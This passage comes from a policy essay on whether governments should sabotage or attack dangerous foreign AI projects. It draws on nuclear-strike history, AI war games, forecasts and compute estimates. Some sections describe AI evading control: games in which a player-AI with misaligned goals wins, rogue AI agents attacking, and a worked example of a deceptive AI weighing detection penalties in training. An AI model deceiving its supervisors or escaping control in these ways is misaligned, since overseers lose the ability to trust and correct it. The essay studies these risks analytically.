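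Germany had a nuclear programme, but in 1942 its leaders decided against an industrial effort to build a bomb, and its scientists never got a reactor working. The Allies did not know this. They attacked what they took to be the programme's main bottleneck, the Norsk Hydro plant in occupied Norway, which made the heavy water that German scientists wanted for their reactors. A British commando raid failed in 1942. Norwegian commandos blew up the heavy-water equipment in February 1943, but the Germans had it running again within months. In November 1943, as Fuhrmann recounts, Allied aircraft dropped hundreds of bombs on the plant and set production back by only a few months. When the Germans then tried to move the heavy water out of Norway, saboteurs sank the ferry carrying it.

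The Allies needed several operations over more than a year to shut down one known plant, even with local help. They denied Germany the heavy water, but this probably made no difference to the war, because Germany was not on course to build a bomb.

In November 1944, the American intelligence mission Alsos found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany's atomic bomb project was still at an early stage of research. The Manhattan Project did not slow down. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left soon afterwards because Germany had given up, but almost none of his colleagues followed. He later recalled hearing General Leslie Groves, the Manhattan Project's director, say earlier in 1944 that the project's real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union. The United States tested its first bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered, and dropped two on Japan in August.

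By the time the fear of a German bomb disappeared, the Manhattan Project already had money, staff and military interest behind it. The war with Japan also gave it another purpose, so this case does not prove that every race continues after its original reason is gone. But an AI developer that says it is racing only because of a dangerous rival might also carry on after learning that the rival is far behind.

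### The debate over attacking the Soviet Union

From 1945 to 1949, only the United States had nuclear weapons. The historian Marc Trachtenberg showed in *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988) that many American officials and commentators took preventive war seriously between 1945 and 1954. They expected the American advantage to shrink every year as the Soviet Union built up the ability to devastate American cities. Groves wrote in 1946 that if the United States were truly realistic, it would destroy any unfriendly country's capacity to make atomic weapons before that country could threaten America.

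The CIA considered mid-1953 the most likely date for the first Soviet bomb, but the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. Calls for war continued after the test. In August 1950, Navy Secretary Francis Matthews publicly proposed starting a war to compel cooperation for peace, but the government disowned his speech. A few days later, the air force suspended a general who had told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet bomb sites in a week.

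The military obstacles to an American attack on the Soviet Union changed over time. At first, the United States had few bombs and knew little about its targets, and the Soviet army could have overrun Western Europe in response. By the time the American arsenal was large enough to do decisive damage, the Soviet Union also had nuclear weapons. Moral objections mattered throughout. NSC 68, the government's secret strategy paper of 1950, rejected preventive war partly because many Americans would find it repugnant.

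In 1953, President Dwight Eisenhower still wondered whether the United States might have a duty to start a war at the best moment. In 1954, he asked what the country would do with a victory that left it responsible for a ruined territory from the Elbe to Vladivostok. His government formally ruled out preventive war at the end of that year.

The two superpowers then deterred each other for decades, which shows that people who consider a rival's progress intolerable may find they can live with it. This does not prove that holding back was safe, since the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 could have ended in nuclear war. The debate also shows that a government's best military opportunity may come before it has the means or political support to use it.

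### The plans against China's programme

The best-documented case of a nuclear power deciding whether to attack a rival's programme is the American debate over China. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) reconstructs it from declassified documents. According to one of his advisers, President John F. Kennedy expected a Chinese nuclear test to be perhaps the worst event of the 1960s. In January 1963, his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, told the head of the CIA that Kennedy thought a nuclear China would upset world politics so much that it would be "intolerable".

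American knowledge of the programme was poor. Analysts assumed that China's first bomb would use plutonium, as those of the other nuclear powers had. In March 1963, a spy plane photographed a nuclear complex at Baotou, and analysts wrongly concluded that it contained a plutonium reactor. China was in fact enriching uranium for its bomb at Lanzhou, but American officials thought the plant there had room for only about 1,800 of the 4,000 stages needed to make weapons-grade uranium. The plant produced its first satisfactory highly enriched uranium in January 1964.

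An attack guided by this intelligence might have concentrated on the wrong site. Destroying Baotou would have hurt the programme, because it made an ingredient for enriched uranium, but the most important plant, at Lanzhou, would have survived unless the attackers had hit it too.

In April 1963, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior US military commanders, listed measures the United States could take against China, including blockades, sabotage, an invasion by the Nationalist Chinese government on Taiwan, conventional bombing and the use of a tactical nuclear weapon. Their acting chairman, Curtis LeMay, nevertheless called overt force unrealistic. China might break a nuclear test ban treaty that it had signed under pressure, and an attack by the United States alone could lead to retaliation and escalation.

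Soviet help would have lowered that risk, and China and the Soviet Union were by then openly quarrelling. In July 1963, Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether Nikita Khrushchev would take action against China's programme or accept American action. Khrushchev showed no interest and predicted that nuclear weapons would make China more restrained. In September, American officials discussed a commando raid with Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's leader. Kennedy asked whether 300 to 500 men could fly to a site as distant as Baotou without being shot down, and said he wanted no repeat of the failed Bay of Pigs landing in Cuba.

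Nobody involved in this planning had analysed in depth what a Chinese bomb would change until Robert Johnson, an East Asia specialist at the State Department, did so in 1963. He concluded that the bomb would not alter the balance of military power in Asia, because the United States could strike China with nuclear weapons while China could not strike back at American territory. He expected Chinese leaders to remain cautious and to use the bomb mainly for prestige and political influence.

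In a second study, completed in April 1964, Robert Johnson examined the possible attacks. An American air raid would need a great many flights, Taiwan could not carry out a raid alone, and the United States had no suitable agents inside China. A 100-man team dropped from the air could badly damage a site but not completely destroy it. Even a successful attack would delay China's programme by perhaps four or five years. He expected China to rebuild, probably underground and with stronger air defences, and he warned that it might retaliate against Taiwan or American bases. He thought covert action was the most politically feasible option, but preferred to reserve it for a case of open Chinese aggression.

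On 15 September 1964, as signs of a Chinese nuclear test mounted, President Lyndon Johnson approved his advisers' view that it was better to let the test happen than to make an unprovoked attack alone. They left open joint action with the Soviet Union, but the Soviet ambassador again declined to discuss it. An election was weeks away, and Johnson was campaigning as the candidate of peace. China tested its bomb on 16 October. As late as August, the CIA had predicted that China would not test a bomb before the end of the year. Scientists discovered that the bomb contained uranium only when they examined the radioactive debris.

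China announced that it would never use nuclear weapons first, and has never used them. Robert Johnson had judged the military danger better than Kennedy had. But Kennedy's government had also feared that the Chinese test would encourage other countries to build bombs, and India tested a nuclear device in 1974. Robert Johnson had listed removing India's immediate incentive to build a bomb as one of the main advantages of an attack.

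Robert Johnson lowered two of the estimates used in the decision rule for intervention, the danger and the chance of lasting success, while the risk of escalation stayed high. Burr and Richelson show that at least one White House official thought this work made the question of an attack largely irrelevant. But Bundy remained attracted to the use of force, so better analysis did not by itself produce agreement. An American government that feared a Chinese AI project could make a similar mistake by planning how to destroy it before asking how dangerous it was.

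### Osirak and al-Kibar

Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981, before it started operating. Prime Minister Menachem Begin said afterwards that Saddam Hussein would otherwise have produced three, four or five bombs, and compared the danger to another Holocaust. France had supplied the reactor for peaceful research, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was monitoring it. The attack destroyed the reactor and killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian.

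In *Revisiting Osirak*, Braut-Hegghammer uses Iraqi sources to argue that the attack on the Osirak reactor triggered a covert weapons programme that had not existed before. She adds in a Belfer Center policy brief, *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, that Iraq wanted to use the reactor to gain the knowledge it would need if it later acquired a more suitable one free of international monitoring, and did not intend to make plutonium for weapons in it. After the attack, Iraq pursued nuclear weapons with far more determination, and it was on the verge of being able to build them when the Gulf War interrupted the programme in 1991.

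Others have long considered the raid a success. Dick Cheney, the American secretary of defence during the Gulf War, thanked Israeli pilots for making the war easier. Amos Yadlin, who flew in the raid and later headed Israeli military intelligence, wrote that Iraq's programme never fully resumed. The American Conservative's *Attacking Iran All But Guarantees Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* disputes this, citing what Iraq did over the following decade.

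Both views are partly right. The raid closed a route to plutonium, and Braut-Hegghammer agrees that Iraq had to take a harder and slower technical path. Saddam never got a bomb, but the raid alone did not stop him, since Iraq came close to building one ten years later and then lost a war. During that war, American bombers missed some nuclear sites because the Americans did not know they existed. Inspectors found and dismantled much of the programme afterwards.

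If Braut-Hegghammer is right, the decision rule's *s*, the chance that intervention prevents a catastrophe, needs a correction because an attack can cause a rival to start a dangerous project it would not otherwise have pursued. If this effect outweighs the damage the attack does, *s* is negative, and the attack is a mistake even if it costs nothing and carries no risk of war.

Israel's attack on a Syrian reactor at al-Kibar in September 2007 went better. Syria was building the reactor with North Korean help and had not yet begun operating it. The attack heavily damaged the building, Syria bulldozed the rest, and few leaders objected. Syria is not known to have built another reactor. President George W. Bush had turned down an Israeli request that the United States bomb the site, because he thought attacking a sovereign country without warning or an announced justification would cause "severe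 blowback". The muted reaction suggests that he overestimated the blowback, at least for Israel.

Syria's programme was easy to stop because it depended on one site and a foreign supplier. The Belfer Center brief proposes a general pattern on this basis. States with little nuclear infrastructure may find it too expensive and difficult to start again after an attack. Those that have partly mastered the technology may either give up or become more determined. States that have fully mastered it can rebuild quickly, and an attack may speed up their pursuit of a bomb. The brief presents this as a plausible hypothesis, and too few attacks have taken place to test it properly.

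### Stuxnet and the strikes on Iran

Iran was a much harder target. Before any open attack, the computer worm Stuxnet made its uranium centrifuges at Natanz spin at damaging speeds while their operators saw normal readings. This is the best-known act of cyber sabotage against a nuclear programme. Experts widely attribute it to the United States and Israel, which have never officially acknowledged it. Researchers discovered the worm in 2010, after it had spread to computers in many other countries.

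The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research organisation, estimated that Stuxnet might have destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges, roughly a tenth of those installed. American officials told *The New York Times* that the operation set Iran back by 18 months to two years. Other analysts thought the delay was much shorter, because Iran soon replaced the centrifuges and its total output of enriched uranium kept rising. Ivanka Barzashka's *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013) argued that the attack may have helped Iran in the long run by exposing weaknesses it could then correct. Stuxnet shows that covert sabotage can damage a well-guarded project without starting a war. But it delayed Iran by at most about two years, and Iran knew afterwards what to defend against.

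Israel attacked Iran openly on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined on 22 June with strikes on nuclear sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. Israel said Iran could build a bomb within months. American intelligence agencies had told Congress in March that Iran was not building one, although its stock of enriched uranium was far larger than any civilian use required. The IAEA estimated that by mid-June Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, which is close to weapons grade.

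Estimates of the delay differed widely in the weeks that followed. The American Defense Intelligence Agency first estimated a few months, in an assessment that leaked within days. The Pentagon later estimated one to two years, and the director of the CIA said that Iran would need years to rebuild several key facilities. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, thought that Iran could be enriching some uranium again within months.

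These estimates partly measure different things. A country may need years to rebuild its large plants but far less time to turn existing material into a weapon at a small hidden site. After the strikes, nobody outside Iran could confirm where its enriched uranium was, and Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA. The strikes had destroyed known equipment but left the attackers knowing less about what remained. Israel and the United States attacked Iran again in 2026, so even they did not consider the first strikes sufficient.

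Critics had expected a reaction like Iraq's. Messmer (2024), in *Why Israel should be wary of a strike on Iran’s nuclear programme*, used Osirak as a warning six months before the strikes, and Chellaney (2025), in *Israel’s preemptive war could finally push Iran to go nuclear*, argued that the strikes might have made an Iranian bomb inevitable. This prediction will be hard to test soon. It took a decade and captured records to discover what the Osirak raid had done.

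Iran also shows how hard it is to attack a programme spread over several sites. Fuhrmann listed six sites that an attacker would probably have to destroy. If each attack has an independent 90% chance of success, the chance of destroying all six is only about 53%, assuming there are no others.

### What the statistics add

*Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2012) summarises two studies of attacks on nuclear facilities. Fuhrmann and Kreps collected every known attack since 1941, in war or peace, and every case they could find in which a state seriously considered attacking. They found only two attacks outside ongoing wars, Israel's strikes on Osirak and al-Kibar.

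States considered attacking far more often than these two cases suggest. Besides the American plans against China, Fuhrmann describes several episodes in which a state considered an attack but did not carry it out.

| Possible attacker | Target | When | What stood in the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt | Israel's Dimona site | 1967 | Israel struck first and destroyed most of Egypt's air force |
| Soviet Union | Chinese nuclear facilities | 1969 | Border talks eased the crisis |
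| Soviet Union | South Africa's Y Plant | 1970s | The United States did not agree to help |
| India | Pakistan's Kahuta plant | 1982–87 | Among other things, fear of international condemnation |
| United States | North Korean facilities | 1994 | The likely cost of war, and then a diplomatic deal |

India's Prime Minister Indira Gandhi approved an attack but called it off at the last minute. The Soviet Union considered attacking China in 1969, even though China already had nuclear weapons. Iraq fired missiles at Dimona in 1991, when Israel was already a nuclear power, but they missed by a wide margin.

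How threatened a state feels is the best predictor of whether it will attack another country's nuclear programme. *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2009) found that states are more likely to attack or consider attacking if they expect the other country to use nuclear weapons or behave aggressively. A history of violent conflict between the two countries and an authoritarian government in the target country both make this more likely. In the article version, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) estimated a coefficient of 2.845 for violent conflict, with a standard error of 1.006. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.9 to 4.8, so the direction of the effect is much more certain than its size. Other researchers have reproduced the coefficient from the original data and code, which rules out a calculation error but does not show that the same pattern would appear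 in new cases.

In the 2009 study's data as a whole, the fear of retaliation or condemnation did not deter attacks, but such costs mattered a good deal in the American decisions on China and North Korea. Both findings can be true, because states may consider force mainly when they feel threatened and then weigh the costs before using it. The study counts serious consideration as well as actual attacks, so it is better at explaining why leaders ask for plans than why they carry them out.

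The data also depend on which secrets governments have released. Bundy wrote in 1988 that the discussions about China were just talk, but documents released later proved that officials had made real plans. Similar plans in more secretive countries may never become public, so the true number of attacks that governments considered is probably higher.

In 2012, Fuhrmann and Kreps thought an attack on Iran's nuclear programme was less likely than the news suggested, partly because Israel and Iran had never fought each other directly. The two countries exchanged missile and air attacks in 2024, and Israel struck the programme the following year. The attack fits Fuhrmann and Kreps's theory, but their forecast would have misled anyone who assumed that relations between the two countries would stay the same.

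Their second study examines whether 16 attacks between 1942 and 2007 delayed the target's programme. The peacetime attacks caused modest delays. Wartime attacks were less effective, because bombs often missed or the attackers did not know where the important sites were. These results may overstate how well attacks would work against harder targets, since states usually attack when they expect to succeed.

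The attacks that worked best came well before the target was close to a bomb. But early attacks are also the hardest to justify under international law and the most likely to hit a programme that would never have produced a weapon. The Rising Powers Initiative reports that states run a growing risk of attack as they approach a bomb and a much lower one once they have it. Military conflict of all kinds thus seems to become more likely as the matter becomes politically urgent, by which time attacks on nuclear sites are less likely to succeed.

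South Africa dismantled its bombs, and American pressure led Taiwan and South Korea to abandon weapons programmes, in each case without an attack. The agreement that ended the North Korean crisis of 1994 eventually collapsed, and North Korea tested a nuclear device in 2006. But that was 12 years after the crisis, more than twice the delay Robert Johnson expected from bombing China. The comparison is rough because the countries differ, but it counts against assuming that force is more reliable than diplomacy.

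### How well the comparison fits AI

Large AI data centres resemble nuclear plants in that satellites can find them but cannot show everything that happens inside. The photographs of Lanzhou and Baotou showed buildings and power lines, but analysts still misjudged which plant mattered. AI is probably even harder to monitor. Outsiders can detect a nuclear test, as American sensors immediately did with China's, but a developer can test a dangerous AI system without anyone outside noticing.

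Destroying equipment also does less lasting harm to an AI project than to a nuclear programme, because better training methods keep reducing the number of chips a project needs, while the amount of uranium a bomb needs changes little. If an attack destroyed nine-tenths of a project's chips and the developer could not replace any, the remaining tenth would be enough to train the same system after about two years at the slowest rate of improvement Barnett cites, or less than seven months at the fastest.

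Once a dangerous AI system has been trained, its developer could move it before an attack, just as Iran could move enriched uranium out of a plant before anyone bombed it. The developer can also copy the model's weights, which makes them even harder to destroy than uranium. Nuclear history therefore supports attacking an AI project, if at all, only before it has finished its dangerous system, which is also when outsiders are least certain what the project will produce.

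AI may also leave governments too little time to deliberate as the Americans did over China. Mao approved the Chinese programme in January 1955, and China tested its bomb almost ten years later. The Kennedy and Johnson governments decided not to attack more than three and a half years after an intelligence report confirmed the programme. Drawing up a single bombing plan took over four months of that time, and Robert Johnson's reassuring studies came more than two years after the report. If an AI project became dangerous within a year of being noticed, a government working at the same pace would by then have plans for an attack but no careful assessment of the danger.

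AI could be easier to control in one important way, because a government can close the private AI companies that answer to it, whereas nearly all the nuclear cases involved state programmes that only the governments seeking the weapons could order closed. The nuclear record therefore offers little evidence about this kind of intervention, but it offers more about suppliers. After the Osirak raid, France refused to help Iraq's nuclear programme further, and Fuhrmann and Kreps count such losses of foreign help among the indirect benefits of an attack. Chip suppliers could similarly refuse to supply a dangerous AI developer, even without an attack.

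But the comparison with nuclear programmes is weakest where the danger comes from recklessness. A nuclear weapon harms others when its owner decides to use it, so Lyndon Johnson could let China have the bomb and rely on the threat of retaliation. If a developer is about to lose control of its AI, its rivals cannot prevent the accident by threatening retaliation, so the case for stopping the project is stronger than it was for any nuclear programme.

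The same difference gives persuasion a better chance. Mao wanted nuclear weapons to make China safer and more respected, and no scientific finding could have convinced him that building the bomb would in itself destroy China. A reckless AI developer would be among the victims of its own mistake, so evidence of the danger could give it a reason to stop. A malicious developer whose AI obeys it is much closer to the nuclear case, because the threat of retaliation can deter it as long as its AI does not protect it from the consequences.

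## What simulation games and expert judgement show

Historians can study records of how governments decided whether to attack nuclear programmes, but no government has opened comparable records about AI. The closest substitutes are simulation games, in which hundreds of people have practised making decisions about advanced AI, and estimates by forecasters who have thought through Karnofsky's scenario.

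### Races in Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising began in 2018 as a free-form role-playing exercise, and its designers gave it firmer rules in 2019. Usually four teams play governments, such as the United States and China, and companies, such as Alphabet or Baidu. Every team is trying to develop "radically transformative AI", meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Teams spend resources on actions, some of them secret, and roll dice to find out whether the actions succeed.

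Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and their co-authors drew lessons from 43 simulation games played between September 2020 and July 2024. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025) reports that technology companies in the games generally ended up racing, and that they often stressed safety to governments while giving it low priority internally. In-game governments that thought they were falling behind sometimes used military force to stop the leader from deploying radically transformative AI. The designers say this concern has grown over time.

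People who play through an AI race sometimes turn to drastic intervention. But in Axios' account, they do so because they fear falling behind, and a careful leader can cause that fear as easily as a reckless one. This fits Powell's theory of preventive war better than Karnofsky's hope that governments would single out dangerous projects.

Players also repeatedly negotiated international agreements, which then proved hard to keep, probably partly because of secrecy. In one game, an experienced player running China put large resources into secret moves from the first round. Despite unlucky dice rolls in the first two rounds, China built a powerful advantage in cyber operations. Its rivals could not have known from its public moves how strong it was becoming.

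The designers' findings come from structured interviews, conducted by an independent party, about what the three lead facilitators remembered. Facilitators who have watched dozens of games can recognise patterns that a single player would miss, but they may remember a dramatic attack better than a quiet agreement. The word "sometimes" in the findings therefore cannot be converted into a percentage.

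### Which state is the careful one

The AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts AI development, runs a game in which one player acts as the AI. That player draws the AI's goals at random, and they may be aligned, misaligned or a mixture. A participant in two of these games has described how they ended.

In the first game, the United States government was much more competent, and much more worried about AI, than the participants expect the real one to be. It led an international agreement to pause AI development for as long as possible, and the humans won easily. In the second, China was the competent and worried state, and it considered both an AI catastrophe and American dominance unacceptable. The other players acted as they expected their real counterparts to act. The AIs won easily, which the participant attributed to China having much less leverage than the United States.

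If that explanation is right, a careful state also needs power over the leading developers, which it loses if they are in a stronger country. But this evidence comes from only two games, and the AI's randomly drawn goals may have differed between them. Winning through a pause is also much easier if the designers start the game with a government that wants one.

### Advising an American president

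RAND's games focus on decisions inside one government. Its "Day After AGI" exercises simulate a meeting of the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the American president on security. The players receive news of a crisis, discuss options their staffs have prepared, and recommend a response.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes the scenario closest to Karnofsky's. Players first learn from American intelligence agencies that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company announces that it has passed a performance threshold it says amounts to AGI, and asks for direct government support.

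RAND ran this scenario six times. Players had to judge whether China's schedule was realistic and whether the company's claim was true, and they wanted the government to be able to answer such questions quickly. Many of their suggestions would have sped up American development. They often favoured more investment and looser energy regulations, and they looked for ways to give AI companies access to sensitive or even classified data.

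Players disagreed about aggressive action mainly because they disagreed about what AGI would do. Those who thought the first country to reach it would gain a lasting advantage wanted a stronger response, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. They were also more willing to consider steps that would help American AI but could make a crisis with China more dangerous. Predd and colleagues describe these arguments but don't report how many players took each side.

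In these six runs, players who worried more about losing to China than about threats to humanity recommended slowing China down or speeding America up, while those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of America's advantage to reach an understanding with China. In Karnofsky's argument, fear of an AI catastrophe justifies coercion, but here that fear led players towards an agreement. A real government that attacked a rival's project might therefore do so to win the race, and then continue its own project.

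The scenario included no evidence that China was close to deploying an unsafe system or that talks had failed. With such evidence, the safety-minded players might have supported force. "Slowing China down" also includes export controls, so the split between the players does not show that any of them wanted military action.

RAND has run games on other AI crises in the same format. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), the attacker is a group of rogue AI agents. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) covers biological threats that AI makes possible. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes how RAND Europe, working with the UK AI Security Institute and the Canadian institute Mila,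 used the method with three European governments.

| Exercise | Runs | Players | Crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Moonshots | 6 | Acted as the president's senior advisers | China aims for AGI within 12 months |
| Robot Insurgency | 4 | Acted as the president's senior advisers | Rogue AI agents carry out a cyberattack |
| Viral Uplift | 10 | 119 in total | AI contributes to a biological threat |
| European exercises | 3 | 15 to 20 senior officials in each, acting as cabinet members | People misuse AI for cyberattacks |

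These other exercises deal with dangers that would remain if an attack on a state that is ahead failed or came too late, but they offer little guidance on whether to attack. Shenk and colleagues mostly propose ways to notice danger sooner, including tracking the spread of dangerous technology, watching for outbreaks and improving intelligence gathering. A government would need similar information before it could justify force against an AI project.

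### What games can reveal

Games are good at exposing what planners have overlooked. The players in Two Moonshots could not tell whether a company had really built AGI. A real president would face this problem too, since it doesn't depend on the game's rules. A government can fix it before a crisis, for example by hiring people who can test AI systems.

Games with separate teams can also show how officials misread one another. An American player may see a subsidy for domestic AI companies as a precaution, while a player acting as China sees it as the start of a race. RAND's format puts all players on the same side, so it is better suited to finding disagreements within a government.

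Time pressure is harder to reproduce. Rich Girven, who works on the RAND series, reported in 2025 that his team had run 52 exercises using nine scenarios, totalling more than 1,400 player hours. Each exercise lasted two hours, so the average run had about 13 players. An exercise that short can show that people would want to skip normal procedures, but not whether lawyers, allies or a reluctant general would stop them.

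A government can learn from a war game that an attack would probably fail and order the attack anyway. In September 1964, American officials played a war game called Sigma II-64, in which bombing North Vietnam failed to break its will. The players included McGeorge Bundy and Curtis LeMay, who had both been involved in the plans against China. About six months later, the United States began sustained bombing of North Vietnam, and it did not break the country's will.

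### Why games cannot supply probabilities

The designers of a game decide how likely an attack is to work, how fast AI improves and whether it escapes control, so these are assumptions, not findings. For example, if sabotage succeeds on a roll of four or more on an ordinary die, it will succeed half the time, and sensible players will use it accordingly. That 50% is therefore not evidence about *s*, the chance that intervention prevents a catastrophe.

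Players also face no real consequences for starting a war, and a game that ends after a fixed number of rounds leaves no time for retaliation against an attack in the last one. This makes force look less risky than it is. Other influences could make players less willing to use force. People who volunteer for an exercise on AI may be more cautious than the leaders they represent, and players who have just met the other teams informally may find it easier to trust them.

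The small number of runs adds to the uncertainty. Suppose that none of six runs ended in an attack. Even if the true chance of an attack were 39% in each run, six peaceful runs in a row would happen about 5% of the time. For 43 peaceful runs in a row to be equally likely, the chance of an attack in each run would have to be about 7%. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* says that the centre has now run hundreds of simulations. That many runs could show quite precisely how often players attack under a given set of rules, but not whether the rules are right.

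No one seems to have published a series of games designed to test MAIM, the proposed regime of deterrence by sabotage. Such a series could change one rule at a time, such as how well each side can observe the other's project, and compare how often players attack with and without the change. The difference would be more informative than either rate alone, because many of the game's artificial features would affect both rates equally.

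### Two estimates of the careful company's chances

In 2022, the forecaster Eli Lifland, who later joined the AI Futures Project, and the researcher Charlotte Siegmann estimated how likely Magma, the careful company in Karnofsky's scenario, is to avoid an existential catastrophe caused by AI. Lifland said 25% and Siegmann said 56%. Each also gave a range for where they expected their estimate to end up after a few months of full-time thought, 10–50% for Lifland and 42–78% for Siegmann.

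Lifland was more than 95% confident that Magma would eventually have to build an AI whose values were good enough for people to hand it full control of the future. He expected Magma to need a great deal of help from AI along the way, and saw four main routes to success:

- Magma finds an unforeseen theoretical insight (10%).
- It works out something like a general theory of how intelligent agents behave (5%).
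- A rough method, such as having AIs debate each other in front of a human judge, turns out to be enough (5%).
- Researchers learn to read an AI's internal workings well enough to redirect its goals (5%).

These add up to his 25%. He doubted that Magma could instead hold the danger off for many years, because he thought the offence-defence balance was probably unfavourable.

Siegmann assumed that an AI which does what its developers intend is good enough to avoid extinction. She gave a 10–60% chance that AI would turn out this way without months of special work. If it did not, she thought there was a 50% chance that Magma would have useful AI assistants. With them it would avoid catastrophe 50–90% of the time, and without them 10% of the time. Taking the middle of each range gives

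0.35 + 0.65 × (0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.10) = 0.61,

which is close to the 56% from her own model.

Most of the gap between the two estimates could come from the standard each forecaster thought Magma's AI had to meet. Siegmann assumed for simplicity that obedient AI would be enough to prevent a catastrophe, though she did not necessarily believe it. If it were enough in only half of the cases she counted as successes, her 56% would fall to 28%, almost the same as Lifland's figure. They also disagreed about whether alignment might turn out to be easy, but even if Siegmann had put the chance of success without special work at zero, the middle values for the rest of her model would still give 40%.

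Both were more pessimistic than Karnofsky about catching a deceptive AI. He had suggested that even a small increase in the chance of detection could make deception much less attractive, because Magma could punish it heavily in training. They replied that this works only if supervisors rarely punish honest behaviour by mistake. Suppose an AI earns 1 point for honest work and 2 for a deception that nobody notices, and that supervisors catch one deception in 20. A penalty of more than 18 points would then make honesty the better choice. But if supervisors also mistake one honest answer in 20 for a deception, the AI faces the same expected penalty either way, and no penalty would deter it.

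### What the estimates imply for intervention

In the decision rule for intervention, these estimates correspond to a 75% risk of catastrophe for Lifland and 44% for Siegmann. Suppose an intervention has a 50% chance of success and other downsides equivalent to a 1% chance of catastrophe. Using Lifland's estimate, it would be worthwhile even with a 58% chance of causing a comparable catastrophe itself. Using Siegmann's, the limit would be about 27%.

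This calculation overstates the case for force because some of the risk comes from Magma's own system, and stopping Magma's rivals would not make that system safe. Lifland and Siegmann did not separate this risk from the risk posed by rivals. If Magma's system accounted for two-thirds of the risk Lifland estimated, the limit would fall from 58% to about 31%, unless Magma used the extra time to make its system safer.

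However, both estimates assume that Magma is careful and has at least six months before anyone else is likely to deploy a similar system. Lifland said he might be significantly more pessimistic without those advantages. If dangerous developers have already pulled ahead, Magma has no head start, so its chances would probably be worse than 25% or 56%.

The two also doubted that more people working on the problem would help much. Lifland estimated that losing half of them, weighted by talent, would reduce the chance of avoiding catastrophe by only 3% in relative terms, from his estimate of 25% to about 24%. Siegmann's figure was 0.4%. Lifland's main reason was that success depends mostly on how hard alignment turns out to be. If they are right, ordinary safety research will leave most of the danger in place, and governments will have to rely more on measures that buy time.

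Lifland and Siegmann suggested that Magma stop misaligned AIs, help other cautious developers align theirs, and agree with leading companies to deploy whichever system was most aligned, no matter who had built it. They did not conclude that Magma should coerce its competitors into closing. One reason is that luck plays a large part in alignment. In their simple model, a company puts a third more resources into alignment than its rival and then tests its own system. There is still about a 30% chance that the results will lead it to prefer the rival's system. If it had already destroyed the rival's project, it would have lost the better option.

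However, such agreements may take too long. In 2022, Lifland and Siegmann guessed that even in the most favourable scenarios, helping other developers and negotiating the agreements could take from one month to three years, while Magma has less than two years. Their figures are informed guesses, made before anyone could test the kinds of AI that exist now.

No survey or forecast published in 2025 or 2026 seems to cover how likely states are to sabotage foreign AI projects or attack their data centres, or whether the public would support coercive limits on AI in other countries. Polls on domestic regulation are a poor substitute, because someone who wants strict rules for companies at home may still oppose a missile strike abroad. Public support matters to such decisions. The American government rejected preventive war against the Soviet Union partly because it expected public revulsion.

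## Whether less careful developers are pulling ahead

Karnofsky's case for drastic action begins with dangerous developers gaining more resources than careful ones. The debate over whether this is happening is mostly about China, because many American officials and companies treat Chinese developers as the dangerous ones. In late 2026, Chinese developers had far less computing power than the leading American ones, and their best public models were several months behind. But a developer's nationality is a poor guide to how careful it is. In the latest edition of one independent comparison, the American company xAI has a worse safety rating than two of the three Chinese companies.

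### Computing power and money

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much AI computing power as their Chinese rivals. The estimate includes the computing power Chinese laboratories rent abroad, according to the newsletter ChinaTalk, which analysed it in December 2026.

National totals are less lopsided. The United States had about 74% of the world's high-end AI computing power and China 14%, a ratio of about 5 to 1, according to an October 2025 Federal Reserve analysis cited by Just Security. One reason the gap is smaller is that national totals include many chips that frontier developers do not use. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google and Meta together probably used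 less than half.

China's total computing power is uncertain. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts it at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, a unit based on an Nvidia chip from 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, though the amount could be anywhere from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The 660,000 figure is roughly a third of China's total, which implies a total nearer 2 million.

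Much of this supply is vulnerable. According to IFP figures in Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*, China gets nearly a quarter of its computing power through remote access and another fifth from smuggled chips. The United States began restricting this remote access in November 2026. Chinese factories cannot yet make up for such losses. Hudson Institute reports that IFP expects Huawei, China's leading chip designer, to produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300 chips in 2026, compared with 6.89 million for the United States. The Chinese company CXMT has begun making a type of fast memory that South Korean suppliers began shipping in 2022, but only a fifth of its output is usable.

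American developers also have much more money than Chinese ones. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reports private AI investment of $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*.

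More computing power does not guarantee a better model, though. Epoch AI has estimated how many calculations developers used to train several models released in 2025, and it scores each one on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many tests into one number.

| Model | Developer | Released | Training calculations | ECI score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
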